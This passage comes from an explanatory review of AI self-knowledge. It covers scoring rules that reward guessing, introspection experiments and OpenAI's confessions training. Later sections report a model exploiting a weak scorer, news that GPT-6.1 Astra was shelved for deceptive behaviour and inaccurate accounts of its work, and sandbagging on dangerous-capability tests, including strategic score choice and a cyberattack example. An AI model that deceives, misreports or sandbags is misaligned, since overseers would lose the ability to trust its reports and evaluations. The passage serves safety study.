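| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
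| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 1, a program that always answered "I don't know" would outscore both models. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had known.

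Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for errors. It helped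 even with no penalty, because the models then used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods developers adopt. It does not show that new scoring rules would make the next generation of models less overconfident, because nobody trained a model under them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, reporting that moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" in training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

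The incentive argument also explains why a model answers when it should abstain better than it explains why a model overstates its confidence. A student who guesses in an exam may know that it is a guess, and ordinary test scoring gives a model no direct reason to exaggerate when researchers ask it for a probability. The models exaggerated even in Barkan and colleagues' job offers, where doing so lost money. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero when they answered normally at the stated penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by never answering, so stating the rule was not enough to make them cautious.

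People's preferences may be another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on these ratings learn to sound certain. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove this pressure.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a three-way choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats all errors alike, although a wrong elevator capacity can do far more harm than a wrongly expanded acronym. The appropriate penalty for an error depends on how the model is used, and a model can respond to that penalty properly only if it can estimate *p*. The ranking scores above suggest that current estimates are often too weak for this.

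### Can a model observe its own internal state?

It is hard to tell whether a model forecasts its own success by observing itself or by drawing on general knowledge, so some researchers have changed a model's internal activity and asked whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, does this by adding the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. The researchers tell the model that they may insert "thoughts", then compare its answers with its answers in control trials, where they insert nothing.

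The models could sometimes tell when a concept had been inserted and name it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an inserted thought, then identified it as capital letters. The timing matters because a model that had already started writing about capital letters could have inferred the insertion from its own text.

The prompt published in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a related study, tells the model that half of the trials contain an inserted thought. Control trials without an insertion are necessary because a model that always answered "yes" would be right half the time. Naming the concept would not be enough by itself either, because the inserted pattern could make the model more likely to produce the related word. The evidence is strongest when a model rarely claims to detect anything in the controls, reports the insertion before naming the concept,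 and names it correctly. Another language model judges the answers, and it may make errors.

This design provides better evidence of access to internal states than forecasts do, because the inserted thought is not in the text the model reads. But the access it shows is narrow and unreliable. Some descriptions may also be embellishments, according to the Anthropic study. For example, a model that calls an inserted thought "overly intense" may be responding to the wording of the prompt. A model could also notice a strong artificial signal but not notice that it lacks the knowledge to finish a task, and so still give a 73 percent chance to repairs that succeed 35 percent of the time.

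### Training models to admit what they did

A model that could observe itself perfectly might still give a false report if training rewarded one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After the model answers a request, the developers ask it for a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

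A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it gained from cheating and can earn more by admitting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and still keep the reward from cheating. They hypothesize that this produces honest confessions.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions or misbehave in similar ways. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4 percent. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, in which case the share of violations left unreported depends on how often the model broke the rules. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in 10 percent.

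According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A model can't admit a failure it hasn't recognized, so better incentives cannot fix these errors.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak scorer, so its answers got worse while their scores rose. But its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

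*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that honesty is probably the easiest course for models today but doubts that it will remain so. If a model falsely reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. An admission of a specific violation is easier to check because the model can point to the evidence. Confessions may therefore work best when the scorer could have found the problem with some effort, and worst when a capable model has learned what the scorer will miss.

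A model can also confess accurately without access to its internal states. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "12" or "18" after each sentence, although the sentences did not have those lengths. The model reported the failure in its confession, but any reader could have found it by counting the words. A harder test would require the model to report something that the record does not reveal, such as whether it had made less effort than it could have.

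OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions expose bad behavior but do not prevent it. The tests were also artificial, so the model might have been more honest because it recognized them as tests.

Reports about a later OpenAI model suggest that agents still give inaccurate accounts of their own work. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behavior than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety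 evaluations.

Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying more mildly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it tells the user about its work. An inaccurate account can come from confusion or deception, and the news reports include no test results showing which was more common. They do show that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to count against a release.

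According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the deception and reward correct behavior in training. This training will have the weakness the LessWrong critic describes if the graders can check only part of what an agent did.

### When a model understates its abilities

A model can also have a reason to appear less capable than it is. For example, a model that pursued its own release could gain by answering some questions wrongly on a test of dangerous skills if a high score would delay that release. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

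Barkan and colleagues point out that a model needs accurate self-knowledge to reach a chosen score. Suppose it can solve 60 of 100 questions but predicts it can solve 80, including the 60. To get 50 right, it tries 50 of the 80 and deliberately fails the other 50. Three-quarters of those it tries are within its ability, so it gets about 37 or 38 right. They conclude that current models would undershoot their targets by a significant and probably detectable amount.

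This is only partly reassuring, because a model could deliberately score low without predicting its results accurately. If it can reason before answering, it could solve each question first and then decide whether to give the correct answer, which is easier than forecasting its success. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the experiments on short tasks, so those results do not cover this case. To recognize that a score was too low, evaluators would also need an independent estimate of the model's ability.

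Better self-prediction would help an honest agent decline work it cannot do, which was the purpose of CAML, but it would also help a dishonest agent choose a believable score or attempt only the forbidden actions it was likely to complete. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step could expose the attack, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more dangerous.

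Giving a model credit for answering "I don't know" makes sandbagging harder to detect, because the answer looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as higher scores on the same questions when the instructions contain no hint that a high score has consequences.
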